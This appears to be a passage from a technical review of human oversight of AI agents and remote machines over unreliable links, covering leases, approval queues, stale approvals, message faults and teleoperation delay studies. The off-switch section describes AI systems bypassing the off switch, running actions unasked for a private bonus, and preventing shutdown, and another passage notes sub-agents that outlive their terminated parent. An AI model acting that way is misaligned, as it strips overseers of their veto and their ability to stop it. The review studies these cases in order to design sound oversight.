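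Clock errors are dangerous when the agent's clock runs slow or the supervisor's runs fast, because the supervisor may believe that the lease has ended while the agent is still using it. A clock that runs 1% slow stretches a 60-second lease to about 60.6 seconds and a one-hour lease by about 36 seconds. The opposite errors make the agent stop too early, which wastes time but is safe. Gray and Cheriton considered clock failures much rarer than crashes or lost messages, but laptops that go to sleep are a modern exception. Some computer timers stop during sleep, so an agent that wakes after eight hours could find 40 seconds left on a lease that expired the night before.

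If only the agent checks its lease, it may still act after the lease expires, either because it stalls for, say, 10 seconds between the check and the action or because a fault makes it skip the check. HearthNet's coordinating agent therefore rejects commands that carry an expired lease. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) also places the check at the moment when an action would take effect, but the study tested an implementation in only one domain. Neither check can stop an action already under way. If an agent starts a ten-minute deletion in the last second of its lease, the deletion continues unless something else interrupts it.

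Leases also help control sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone terminates the agent that launched them, and recommends passing the interruption down to them. That signal can be lost, but each sub-agent's permission will still expire if its lease ends no later than its parent's.

With a lease, an agent that misses a stop command still stops when the lease expires, but a network fault that outlasts the lease also halts useful work. Suppose an agent performs 120 actions an hour. With a 60-second lease, a lost stop command allows about two more actions, but a ten-minute network fault idles the agent for about nine minutes. With a one-hour lease, the agent works through the fault, but a lost stop command may allow 120 more actions. The lease should be short enough that noticing a problem, reviewing it and waiting for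 the lease to expire all fit inside the intervention window. A lease of many hours is acceptable for an agent drafting a contract that nobody will sign for three days, but probably not for an agent with permission to send payments.

In Gray and Cheriton's setting, short leases added very little traffic. A 10-second term cut the traffic from checking for changes to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked every time, and total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. These figures are for file access in the 1980s and don't show what term would be best for an AI agent. They also apply to a network that is mostly up, but an agent on a poor link would spend much of its time halted.

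Who renews the lease matters as much as its length. If software renews it automatically, renewal shows that the link and the software work, but not that anyone is watching. Requiring a person to press a button every minute would show that someone is there, but few people would tolerate this for long, and those who did would soon press the button without looking.

### How much a supervisor needs to hear

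A lease limits how long a system runs without contact. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a process by measuring and correcting it. When contact is poor but not absent, it gives minimum requirements for some processes. It is most informative about unstable processes, in which a small deviation grows by itself, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a hand. Suppose the deviation grows by a factor of 1.25 at every time step if uncorrected.

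The data-rate theorem gives the least information that can keep such a process under control. Imagine a controller that knows the deviation only to within some range. After one step, the range is 1.25 times as wide. A message of one bit can say which half of the range is the true one, which halves the width. In general, *R* bits per step divide the range into 2ᴿ parts, so the range stays bounded only if 2ᴿ is greater than the growth factor *a*:

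*R* > log₂ *a*

For *a* = 1.25 the minimum is 0.32 bits per step, no matter how the messages are chosen. One bit every three steps is just enough, because three steps widen the range by a factor of 1.25³ = 1.95 and the bit halves it. One bit every four steps is too little, because four steps widen the range by a factor of 1.25⁴ = 2.44.

This form of the theorem assumes a linear process with a known growth factor, bounded disturbances, and messages that arrive on time and without error. It guarantees only that the deviation stays bounded, and that bound can be too large to be acceptable. If every step adds the same small disturbance, sending one bit every three steps leaves a range of deviation 61 times as wide as sending one bit every step.

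Lost measurements lead to a different threshold. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied an estimator that receives each measurement with probability λ, independently of the others. The Kalman filter is the standard method for estimating the state of a linear process from noisy measurements. When a measurement is missing, the variance of the error (its average squared size) grows by a factor of *a*², plus some new noise. This happens with probability 1 − λ, so the average stays finite only if (1 − λ)*a*² is less than 1. The critical arrival rate is therefore

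λ = 1 − 1/*a*²

At *a* = 1.25, the threshold arrival rate is 1 − 1/1.5625 = 0.36. If more than 36% of measurements arrive, the expected squared error stays bounded. Otherwise it grows without limit. In a simulation by Sinopoli and colleagues, raising the arrival rate slightly across this threshold reduced the error by a factor of about 1,000. The exact formula holds when there is a single quantity to track, and in some larger systems. For the general case, they prove that a threshold exists but give only bounds on it.

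Even at an arrival rate of 30%, the estimator is usually close to the truth soon after a measurement arrives, but rare long gaps make the expected error variance grow without bound. A gap of 20 missing measurements has a probability of about 1 in 1,250, but it multiplies the error variance by about 7,500.

A high average arrival rate offers little protection when losses cluster into outages, because long gaps become common. On the bursty link from the heartbeat example, 95% of messages arrive, but each loss has an 80% chance of being followed by another. During an outage, the variance is multiplied by 1.5625 at each step. Since 0.8 × 1.5625 = 1.25 is greater than 1, the expected squared error is unbounded, even though 95% arrival is far above the 36% threshold for independent losses. Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledged that their independence assumption needed improvement, and Mo and Sinopoli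 (2012), in a paper also called *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, analysed losses in which one outcome affects the next.

For human supervisors, these results apply most directly to physical machines under remote control. They imply that reports must arrive more often when the situation can go wrong faster, and that below some rate, better displays or smarter software won't help. They also suggest that making the process less unstable can substitute for a better link. If a vehicle slows down so that its deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 per step instead of 1.25, the critical arrival rate falls from 36% to 17%.

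These theorems can't be used to calculate a "safe" number of reports per hour for a coding agent, because nobody knows the growth factor for an agent's mistakes. If the agent pauses while it waits, its mistakes may not grow at all, and neither theorem sets a positive minimum when deviations die out by themselves. Meeting the minimum also doesn't show that oversight is good, because the theorems assume an ideal receiver who extracts everything useful from each message, and a tired person reading a 7,000-word log extracts far less.

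### When the AI knows things the human doesn't

The systems discussed so far follow their designers' rules about asking and stopping. Other researchers study when an AI that chooses for itself would choose to wait for a human. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and others (2017), an AI that is unsure what a human wants does best by letting the human decide, because the human knows what they want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows.

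The game has two players, a human and an AI, who each see only part of the situation. The AI can act immediately, which counts as disabling the off switch, shut itself down, or wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off. Both players receive the same payoff, so their goals are identical. Asking the human carries no penalty, the human is perfectly rational, and both players know the rules and each other's strategy.

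In one of the paper's examples, the AI has code that would delete files for the human. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
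| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. Running it would have an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the human agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The players can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks first only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and agrees to run it only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does better. So even when the AI shares the human's goals exactly and the human is perfectly rational, the AI does best by sometimes bypassing the off switch.

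If the AI in this example can send one bit indicating which type of code it has, it can always wait, and the human will make the right choice in every case, for an average payoff of 2. More generally, extra messages can never lower the best achievable payoff, because the players could ignore them.

It is tempting to conclude that more communication also makes the AI defer more. Garber and colleagues prove that this can fail when the channel is too narrow for everything the AI knows. The next table adapts an example from the paper's appendix. The AI sees which of three scripts it has, the human sees which of four machines it would run on, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. (With the paper's own payoffs, always waiting ties for best with two messages. Changing the third column breaks the tie, so the proposition stands.)

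| | Script X | Script Y | Script Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine 1** | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| **Machine 2** | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| **Machine 3** | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| **Machine 4** | +10 | +10 | +10 |

With no messages, the AI does best by always waiting. The human allows the script only on machine 4, and the average payoff is 30/12 = 2.50.

If the AI can choose between two messages but still always waits, it has to use the same message for two of the scripts, and the best it can achieve is 38/12 = 3.17. It does slightly better, at 39/12 = 3.25, if it uses the messages to distinguish X from Y, where mistakes do more damage, and runs Z without asking. With three messages it can name every script, so it goes back to always waiting and achieves 43/12 = 3.58. The human therefore loses the veto over Z when the AI has two messages and regains it when the AI has three.

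Losing the veto can be harmful even though it raised the payoff. Suppose both players have misjudged script Z, and running it on machine 3 has a payoff of −100 instead of +3. The plan that runs Z unasked now averages −5.3, while the plan that always waits with two messages still gets 3.17, because the human would have refused Z on machine 3 anyway. The first plan therefore risks a large loss for a gain of 0.08. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, which is a good reason not to treat the strategy with the highest payoff as the best design.

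Giving the human better information can also make the AI ask less often. In a variant of the file example, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the AI always waits. Once the human sees the full number, the best payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the AI now runs one type of code without asking. These games show that such cases are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice.

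In the model, the channel is narrow but perfect, and the human always answers. The result changes if some requests go unanswered. In the file example with the one-bit message, suppose the human answers only a fraction *q* of requests and silence counts as refusal. Always waiting then yields 2*q*, while running legacy code without asking and waiting on modern code yields 0.5 + 1.25*q*. When *q* is below 2/3, the AI does better by not asking about legacy code, so a supervisor who misses more than a third of requests gives even a well-meaning AI a reason to ask less.

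### If the goals are not shared

In the original file example, the AI still defers to the human if their goals differ slightly, but not if its own stake in running the code is larger than the harm the human could prevent. Suppose the AI gets a private bonus *b* whenever the code runs, perhaps because its training rewarded finished tasks. When the code is modern, the AI's average payoff is (5 + *b*)/2 if it waits and *b* if it acts. It keeps waiting as long as *b* is less than 5, which is the size of the harm that the human's refusal prevents. Above that, it runs everything, and the human's average payoff drops from 1.75 to 0.5.

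An AI can have reasons besides a bonus to keep running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent could have that preference because it expects to do more good while running. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems have preferences stable enough for the theorem to apply.

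Human error also weakens an AI's incentive to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers an AI that is certain which choice is better and a human who sometimes picks the wrong one. Waiting for the human then sometimes leads to the worse outcome, so acting directly is always better in expectation. An overconfident AI would mistakenly reach the same conclusion.

Some researchers therefore don't rely on shared goals and built-in uncertainty to make an AI wait. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and makes the incentive to ask depend on rewards that the AI learns. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the AI a small set of separate objectives, including a penalty for first moves that permanently remove future options. It proves that these objectives are enough for the AI to accept correction in an adapted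 version of Garber and colleagues' game. That approach seems more promising when the supervisor is often absent, because the AI's willingness to wait doesn't depend on how useful the human's answer is likely to be. But the paper counts an off switch as working if the AI waits, receives "off" and ends up off. This definition doesn't cover an "off" that never arrives, and even a willing AI would then need a lease or another timer to stop.

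## How queued approvals are built and how they go stale

An AI system that waits for approval needs software that can hold its request for hours, match the answer to the request, and carry out the approved action exactly once. Messages can get lost or arrive twice, and the facts behind an approval can change while the request waits.

### One payment from request to action

An agent does the bookkeeping for a small firm. On Friday at 17:40 it is about to pay a supplier €6,400, which requires the manager's approval. The manager has already left and answers on Monday at 9:10. A well-built system would handle the request like this:

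1. The software holds the payment and saves the agent's state, including the conversation so far and the point it has reached.
2. It stores the request under a unique identifier, R-207, with the amount, the payee and an expiry time. Only then does it notify the manager, so the request survives if the notification gets lost.
3. The manager reads the request and approves it.
4. The software checks that R-207 is still open and unexpired, that the payment is the one the manager saw, and that the invoice is still unpaid.
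5. It restores the agent's state, sends the payment to the bank under the identifier R-207, and closes the request.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for agent developers, takes the same approach as Anthropic's documentation. The developer stores the paused run's state and resumes the same run when the decision arrives.

A resumed run may repeat actions it took before the pause. In LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, a paused run waits indefinitely, then restarts the whole step containing the pause from its first line. If that step emails the supplier that payment is on its way and then asks for approval, the supplier gets the email on Friday, before anyone has approved anything, and again on Monday when the run resumes. LangChain advises developers to place such actions after the pause or in a separate step, or to make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them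 changes nothing further. For example, setting an invoice's status to "awaiting approval" is idempotent, but adding €6,400 to a running total isn't, because a repeat would count the amount twice.

Restarting a step can also attach an answer to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order within the step. Suppose a step contains two questions for the manager, first whether to pay the supplier and then whether to pay a courier. The manager approves the supplier's payment, but someone has already paid that invoice by hand, so the restarted step skips the first question. LangGraph then applies the stored "yes" to the courier's payment, which nobody has approved. LangChain therefore warns against skipping or reordering questions.

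AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of a protocol that connects agents to the apps people use to control them, prevents this mix-up by giving each request an identifier that the answer must include. But the user must answer all open requests in a conversation together, and the conversation accepts no other input until they do. This works poorly for a long queue of unrelated requests, because a manager who can approve two payments but has to ask a colleague about a third must delay all three or cancel the third.

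### Approval on another device

Banks and shops needed remote approval before AI agents did. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies how a program can request approval on a person's phone, for example when a shopper pays at a till. The program sends its request to a server, which immediately returns an identifier, its lifetime and a minimum interval between status checks. In the specification's example, the lifetime is 120 seconds and the interval is 2 seconds. Both devices can show a short code, such as "W4SCT", so the person can check that the request on the phone is for the right transaction. A similar code would help a manager tell apart 30 nearly identical payment requests.

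The program can receive the answer in three ways:

- With polling, it keeps asking the server, which replies that the request is pending, denied or expired, or delivers the approval.
- With a ping, the server notifies the program that an answer is ready, and the program collects it.
- With a push, the server sends the answer itself.

A program that uses pings may also poll, in which case a lost ping only delays the answer. A program that uses pushes may not poll, so if a pushed approval is lost and the server doesn't resend it, the program never receives it. Polling, either alone or as a backup to pings, is therefore the better choice for an agent on an unreliable link.

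A two-minute lifetime is reasonable at a till, but R-207 would expire long before the manager saw it on Monday. Without an expiry, a manager could approve in August a payment that the agent requested in May. AG-UI makes expiry optional and treats a late answer as an error. Fernandez and colleagues let the program suggest a lifetime when it sends the request. This seems sensible for agents too, since a payment request and a server restart request go out of date at different speeds.

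The permission that follows an approval has its own time limit. In the specification's example, the program receives an access token, a digital pass that is valid for another 120 seconds. If the person approves and the program collects the token 119 seconds after the request, the token still works until almost four minutes after the request. A designer who wants the action to happen within two minutes of the request has to limit the combined time for collecting the token and using it.

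### Acting exactly once

Once the program has collected an approval, the approval's identifier becomes void, so nobody can redeem it twice. If the server's reply containing the approval gets lost, the program has to ask the person again, which is annoying but safe.

The payment itself needs the same protection. Suppose the bank pays the supplier, but its confirmation gets lost and the agent's software tries again. If the bank keeps a list of identifiers it has processed, it recognises R-207 and returns the original result. But if the software generates a new identifier for each attempt, the bank pays twice and the supplier receives €12,800. The bank also has to record the payment and the identifier in a single operation. Otherwise, a crash after it records the payment but before it records the identifier could lead it to pay again when the retry arrives.

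Many outside systems, including ordinary email, don't check such identifiers, so the agent's software has to find out whether the action happened before trying again. LangChain gives similar advice for workflows in which a separate system handles both approval and execution. The agent should submit the job once, save its identifier and look up its status when the operator returns. If approval is still pending, the agent should wait again instead of submitting a second job. A changed request needs a new job, because the operator approved the original one.

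### What the agent does while it waits

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose a protocol in which the type of message determines how much of the agent's work stops. A request for permission stops the agent immediately. A request for clarification pauses only the current line of work, a request for missing information pauses the work that needs it, and a notification doesn't pause anything. In a simulated case study, an agent repairing an online checkout asks an engineer which of two configuration files is in use, and later asks permission to restart the live service.

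In this design, the agent keeps a connection open while it waits for permission, but saves its state and shuts down while it waits for less urgent answers. This seems backwards when the supervisor is away, because a permission request may have to wait all weekend, and the action can stay blocked without the agent running.

An agent that continues with other work while it waits can invalidate its own request. Suppose the bookkeeping agent moves spare cash into a savings account on Saturday, leaving only €5,000 in the current account. When the manager approves the request on Monday, the account no longer holds the €6,400 needed. The software could prevent this by reserving that amount when it queues the request.

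### Storing messages until contact returns

When the link is down, both sides have to store their messages until it returns. *Bundle Protocol Version 7* (Burleigh, Fall and Birrane, 2022) specifies a way to do this for networks with long delays and interrupted contact. Each message travels in a bundle, which a relay can keep until it can forward it. The bundle carries its creation time, a sequence number and a lifetime in milliseconds, after which its contents are no longer useful. Relays must delete a bundle once its age exceeds its lifetime.

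The lifetime protects against old commands that arrive after the situation has changed. Suppose an inspection robot in a mine loses contact at 8:50. At 9:00 its supervisor sends "drive into tunnel 4". At 9:20 a repair crew enters the tunnel, and the supervisor sends "stay out of tunnel 4". Contact returns at 10:00. If the two commands arrive in reverse order and the robot obeys whichever arrives last, it drives towards the crew.

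If each command expires after 30 minutes, the command to drive in lapses at 9:30 and never reaches the robot. The "stay out" command lapses at 9:50 and doesn't arrive either, so a robot that already had permission to enter would receive no warning about the crew. Commands that permit an action should therefore expire early, while prohibitions should last until someone withdraws them.

A machine without a reliable clock can't compute a message's age itself, so the IETF standard adds an age field to the bundle. Relays add to this field the time they held the bundle and the time it spent travelling, so the robot can tell that a command is 60 minutes old without knowing the time of day.

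The protocol's expiry rule no longer applies once the bundle reaches the robot's control software. If that software puts the command in its own queue for another hour, no relay will delete it. The command therefore needs its own expiry time, which the robot checks immediately before acting. Delivery reports likewise confirm only that the software received a command, not that it processed it. These reports are off by default because they add traffic. A bundle that passes through five machines, including the sender and receiver, can generate nine reports.

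### Six message faults

The table lists the main ways in which messages between a supervisor and an AI system can fail.

| Fault | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost report | The supervisor doesn't learn about a problem or a request | Number the reports to reveal gaps, and resend those without an acknowledgement |
| Lost approval | The agent keeps waiting although a person has said yes | Let the agent ask for the answer, and set an expiry time |
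| Lost stop | The agent keeps working | Resend the command, and use a lease in case no copy arrives |
| Lost acknowledgement | The supervisor can't tell whether a command took effect | Ask for the current status, or resend under the same identifier |
| Duplicate | The same action happens twice | Remember identifiers and ignore repeats |
| Wrong order | An old command overrides a newer one | Number the commands and reject older ones on the same subject |

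Numbering reveals a lost report only when a later one arrives. If reports 1 to 8 arrive and report 9 gets lost, the supervisor sees no gap until report 10 arrives. The agent can fix this by including the number of its latest report in every heartbeat.

Resending a message guards against loss but can create duplicates, so the receiver has to store message identifiers for as long as another copy could arrive. Suppose a bank deletes identifiers after 24 hours, but a relay can hold a payment order for 48. A copy that arrives 30 hours after the first would look like a new order, and the bank would pay twice. Limiting a message's lifetime also limits how long the receiver has to store its identifier.

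A duplicate "stop" command can cause trouble if it arrives late. Suppose a supervisor sends stop command 12 twice, the robot halts, and the supervisor sends command 13 to resume work. If the second copy of command 12 then arrives, the robot halts again and the supervisor doesn't know why. A robot that records that it has obeyed command 13 can ignore the late copy of command 12.

The robot should not reject a command just because a higher-numbered one arrived first. If command 14 is "photograph the valve" and command 15 is "report the battery level", the robot should obey both in either order. Numbering commands separately for each subject allows this. The robot could also hold command 15 until 14 arrives, but a stop command should never wait for an earlier command that is missing. Commands need their own numbers because the Bundle Protocol's sequence number helps identify bundles, but the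 standard lets each implementation choose the order of delivery.

### How quickly approvals expire

An approval can be wrong by the time the action runs, even if every message arrives once and in order. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often this happens in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. They took actions that a reference checker, a program with fixed rules, had approved, and ran the same checker on them again using the state recorded eight steps later. The table gives the share of correct approvals that had become wrong by then, with and without a freshness check that rejects approvals that are too old.

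| Simulated system | No freshness check | With freshness check |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Tuning a simulator of cloud computing | 24.7% | 0% |
| Self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switching between image-recognition models | 6.8% | 0% |
| Assigning jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The freshness check estimates how many steps an approval will remain valid:

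*H* = min(*H*ₘₐₓ, *m* / max(*v*, *ε*))

Here *m* is the margin, the distance between a measured quantity and its permitted limit, and *v* is the average size of its recent changes per step. The small constant *ε* keeps the horizon from becoming very large when the quantity isn't changing, and *H*ₘₐₓ caps the horizon. At each step, the software updates the average by adding 10% of the latest change to 90% of the previous average.

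For example, suppose the sensor network is allowed to lose at most 10% of its data packets and is losing 6%, which leaves a margin of 4 percentage points. If the loss rate has recently changed by an average of 1 percentage point per step, the approval should last 4 steps. Each step takes 0.25 seconds, so a 2-second delay makes the approval 8 steps old when the action is due. This exceeds the 4-step limit, so the software discards the approval and applies a fallback chosen in advance.

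The horizon is only an estimate, because *v* is an average and the next change may be much larger. If the loss rate moves by 0.05 in one step, *v* rises only from 0.01 to 0.014. With a margin of 0.04, the horizon is still two full steps, but another move of 0.05 towards the limit would cross it in one. The formula also does not account for direction, so a loss rate that is improving quickly shortens the horizon as much as one that is getting worse.

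The timing test used approvals from the reference checker instead of human reviewers, which separates the effect of delay from mistakes in the original decision. In a separate test on the sensor network, Shraga and colleagues used four language models as judges, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. After eight steps, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions the models had approved were inadmissible, but these figures include actions they should never have approved.

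The paper does not report how many actions were blocked, which is a serious gap because a check can avoid expired approvals by blocking nearly everything. It reports the effect on performance only for the sensor network, as an average reward. The reward was −960 both with and without the freshness check. A version that used only the margin also eliminated expired approvals, but it lowered the reward to −1050, and rejecting every approval older than a fixed age lowered it to −1200. The freshness check therefore seems to have had little effect on performance in this network, but its effect in the other four systems is unknown.

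Faster approval wouldn't necessarily have helped. In the sensor network and the cloud simulator, the checker's verdict had changed, in either direction, for about 48% of all proposed actions after one step, and this share barely grew with longer delays. In the online marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so reducing the delay would probably have helped more there.

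With steps of 0.25 seconds, a person who takes five minutes to answer is 1,200 steps late, and almost any approval would have expired. A person can't usefully approve single actions in such a fast process, but the same formula can allow days for a slow one. Suppose an agent asks for approval to download a dataset, and the download is safe if the disk is no more than 90% full beforehand. If the disk is 50% full and disk use changes by half a percentage point an hour, the approval should last 80 hours, long enough to cover a weekend.

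Designers should measure an approval's age from when the system collected the information behind it, as Shraga and colleagues do. If the expiry timer started at the approval, the overnight deletion would count as fresh even though the request was five and a half hours old.

### An approval that overwrote newer work

Many approvals depend on something that has no gradual margin, such as whether anyone has edited a file. In November 2026, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, showed what can go wrong. They tested DSH, a research prototype from DeepSeek that manages approvals for coding agents, with live language models:

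1. A first session read a protected file and queued a change for approval.
2. A second session got approval for its own change and saved a newer version of the file.
3. The system released the first session's approval, which nobody had withdrawn.
4. The software confirmed who was asking, which file and operation the approval covered, and that the permission was still in force. It didn't check whether the file had changed, so the first session overwrote the newer work.

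Only one live run reached this situation, so the test shows that the overwrite can happen but not how often. The same software correctly refused to act on withdrawn permissions, so a developer who tested only withdrawal would have missed the overwrite.

The remedy is to store the file's version number with the approval and compare it with the current version when the software writes the change. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 300 constructed cases. Without the comparison, all 160 outdated approvals overwrote newer versions. With it, the software blocked all 160 and still applied all 140 valid approvals, including 100 for changes reapproved after the file changed. In a further 4,000 simulated episodes with different delays, the comparison prevented all 1,502 overwrites of newer work and blocked no valid change.

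The software has to compare versions and write in one indivisible operation. If it writes even a hundredth of a second after comparing, another session can save its work in between, and the write will overwrite that work.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why a fixed time limit can't replace the comparison. Suppose approvals expire after ten minutes. If a reviewer spends half an hour on a file, the approval expires even though nobody else has touched the file. If another reviewer approves a change after one minute, but a colleague edited the file 30 seconds before the approval, the change is still within the time limit and overwrites the colleague's edit.

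A version comparison detects changes only in the records it covers. In the bookkeeping example, if someone pays the invoice by hand on Saturday, the invoice's record changes and the software blocks the second payment. But if the supplier's bank details change in a separate record, the invoice's record stays the same and the software sends the money to the old account. So the approval has to store the version of every record the manager relied on, and the software has to check them all.

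Version checks can also block too many changes. If edits to a shared file arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average, and each review takes half an hour, only about 5% of approvals will still match the file when the reviewer finishes. A change would need about 20 reviews on average to get through. Locking the file during review would solve this but hold up everyone else, so tracking the version of each part separately is often better. An edit to one function then doesn't invalidate an approval for another, unless one depends on the other.

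## Experiments on people who operate machines over slow or broken links

Someone who steers a remote machine by joystick over a slow link relies on an outdated picture for every correction, whereas a stale approval misleads a supervisor only once. Researchers have studied this problem since the early 1960s, mostly with machines that contain no AI. Their results explain why distant supervisors often set goals and leave the steering to software.

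### Move and wait

In 1963, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had people pick up a small block with a remote-controlled gripper whose signal was delayed by up to 3.2 seconds. The operators moved the gripper a little, stopped until they could see the result, and then moved again. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell reported that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously. An operator who kept steering through the delay would have corrected the same error several times before seeing the first correction take effect.

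Moving and waiting keeps the machine under control but takes time. Suppose a task takes *T*₀ seconds without delay and requires *N* waits. If the delay is *d* and the operator's reaction time is *r*, the task takes roughly

*T* = *T*₀ + *N* × (*d* + *r*)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a 10-second task with four waits takes about 15 seconds with a 1-second delay and 24 seconds with a 3.2-second delay. Ferrell could accurately predict completion times from trials without delay, which suggests that waiting accounted for nearly all of the slowdown.

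*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) extended the result to a more capable arm that could move and turn in every direction. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, Black ran a videotape through one recorder and then through a second one 67 centimetres further along. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and placed a plate over a peg. All three moved and then waited, without having been told about this approach. The delay affected the final positioning most, where each small adjustment required its own wait. Holding still was also difficult, because breathing alone could shift the operator's hand enough to spoil an alignment.

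People also move and wait at much shorter delays. In a study of surgical robots, *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many participants did so at delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds.

### Leaving the fast corrections to the machine

Under the formula, a task takes less time if the delay is shorter or the operator waits fewer times. Nobody can shorten the time a radio signal takes to reach the Moon, so Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed reducing the number of waits by giving the remote unit its own computer. The computer would make limited decisions under supervision from Earth.

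This became known as supervisory control. As Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the human gives the machine goals, constraints and plans, and the machine uses its own sensors to carry them out and reports back. When a robot closes its gripper on a valve, for example, its computer can adjust the force many times a second without waiting for the human. The human can then check and correct the robot's work at a slower pace.

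Suppose an operator with a 3.5-second delay must wait eight times while aligning a part manually, which adds about 30 seconds. If the robot aligns the part itself and the operator waits only twice, once to check the starting position and once to check the result, the delay adds about 7 seconds. Sheridan notes that supervisory control can help even without a delay, because a machine can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person.

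Coding agents already work in a similar way. The user sets a task, and the agent runs tests and fixes errors without asking about each one. If an agent requests 12 approvals and each answer takes 20 minutes, it spends four hours waiting. Three approvals, each covering a larger part of the work, would cut this to one hour. But an agent that has misunderstood the goal can do more damage between approvals. Fewer approvals therefore help only if the agent can reliably notice and correct its own mistakes.

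Sheridan describes another remedy for operators who still steer by hand. A computer predicts how the arm will move and draws the prediction over the delayed video, so the operator sees the likely result at once and can make several movements before stopping to check. This method needs an accurate model of the arm and can't show an obstacle that the model doesn't include.

### How much delay people can tolerate

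Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had 10 people drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick. They delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the path. The step from 200 to 300 milliseconds was the first to make a statistically significant difference to either measure. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

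Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that people stop compensating once the delay exceeds 400 milliseconds, because the drop in speed between 400 and 500 milliseconds wasn't significant. The evidence for this limit is weak. Their confidence intervals imply that this drop was still about 60% as large as the one between 200 and 300 milliseconds, and with only 10 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Their proposed maximum delay of 400 milliseconds also seems too high, given that driving had already become worse at 300.

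A larger study, *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, found harm at a much shorter delay. In it, 34 people with different levels of surgical experience performed four tasks with a surgical robot, and they took significantly longer with a delay of 70 milliseconds than with none. People trained in robotic surgery performed at least as well with delays of up to 100 milliseconds as the less experienced groups did without delay, so a single "safe" delay for all operators and tasks seems unlikely.

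### Delays and lost data

Several 2026 studies tested what happens when a link slows or drops data. Some replaced the human operator with a computer, which makes runs easier to repeat but leaves out how people adapt.

In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) had a computer, rather than a person, steer a car from delayed camera images in 180 simulated drives at a target speed of 30 km/h. The equipment itself delayed the video by about 62 milliseconds, and Khalil and Kwon added the further delays listed in the table. Each row covers 30 drives.

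| Added video delay | Added command delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

Doubling the added video delay from 75 to 150 milliseconds cut the completion rate by almost half. With the longer delay, the video takes 211 milliseconds to arrive, and a car at 30 km/h travels about 1.8 metres in that time. The computer therefore steers based on a position the car has already left, overshoots, and overcorrects in the other direction. A total added delay of 225 milliseconds had a similar effect whether it was all on the video or split between the video and the commands, which fits the idea that the total delay matters more than any one part of it.

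The completed runs alone gave a misleading picture. They stayed much closer to the lane's centre with 150 milliseconds of video delay and 75 milliseconds of command delay than with 225 milliseconds of video delay alone, even though slightly fewer runs were completed under the split delay. Khalil and Kwon explain that the worst runs had crashed and so were left out of the average. A company that judged its AI agents only by the tasks they finished could make the same mistake.

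Khalil and Kwon kept the computer's settings the same at every delay, but human drivers can slow down or stop when steering becomes difficult, so the sharp drop may not apply to them. Even so, the drop began close to the typical target delay for remote-driving systems, which *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) gives as 100–150 milliseconds.

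In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, Ding and Eskandarian (2026) used a simple program as the driver in simulations, and had a human with a steering wheel and pedals drive a one-tenth-scale car over a real 4G network. Software on the car could correct for slopes, wind and uneven ground while the human chose the speed and direction. When commands took 500 milliseconds to arrive, a wheel crossed the edge of the lane by up to 15 centimetres without this correction, but the wheels stayed at least 20 centimetres inside with it. This supports the case for local correction, but each lane-keeping figure is an average of only three trials with a small, slow car. Ding and Eskandarian also didn't measure the effect of lost data separately from delay.

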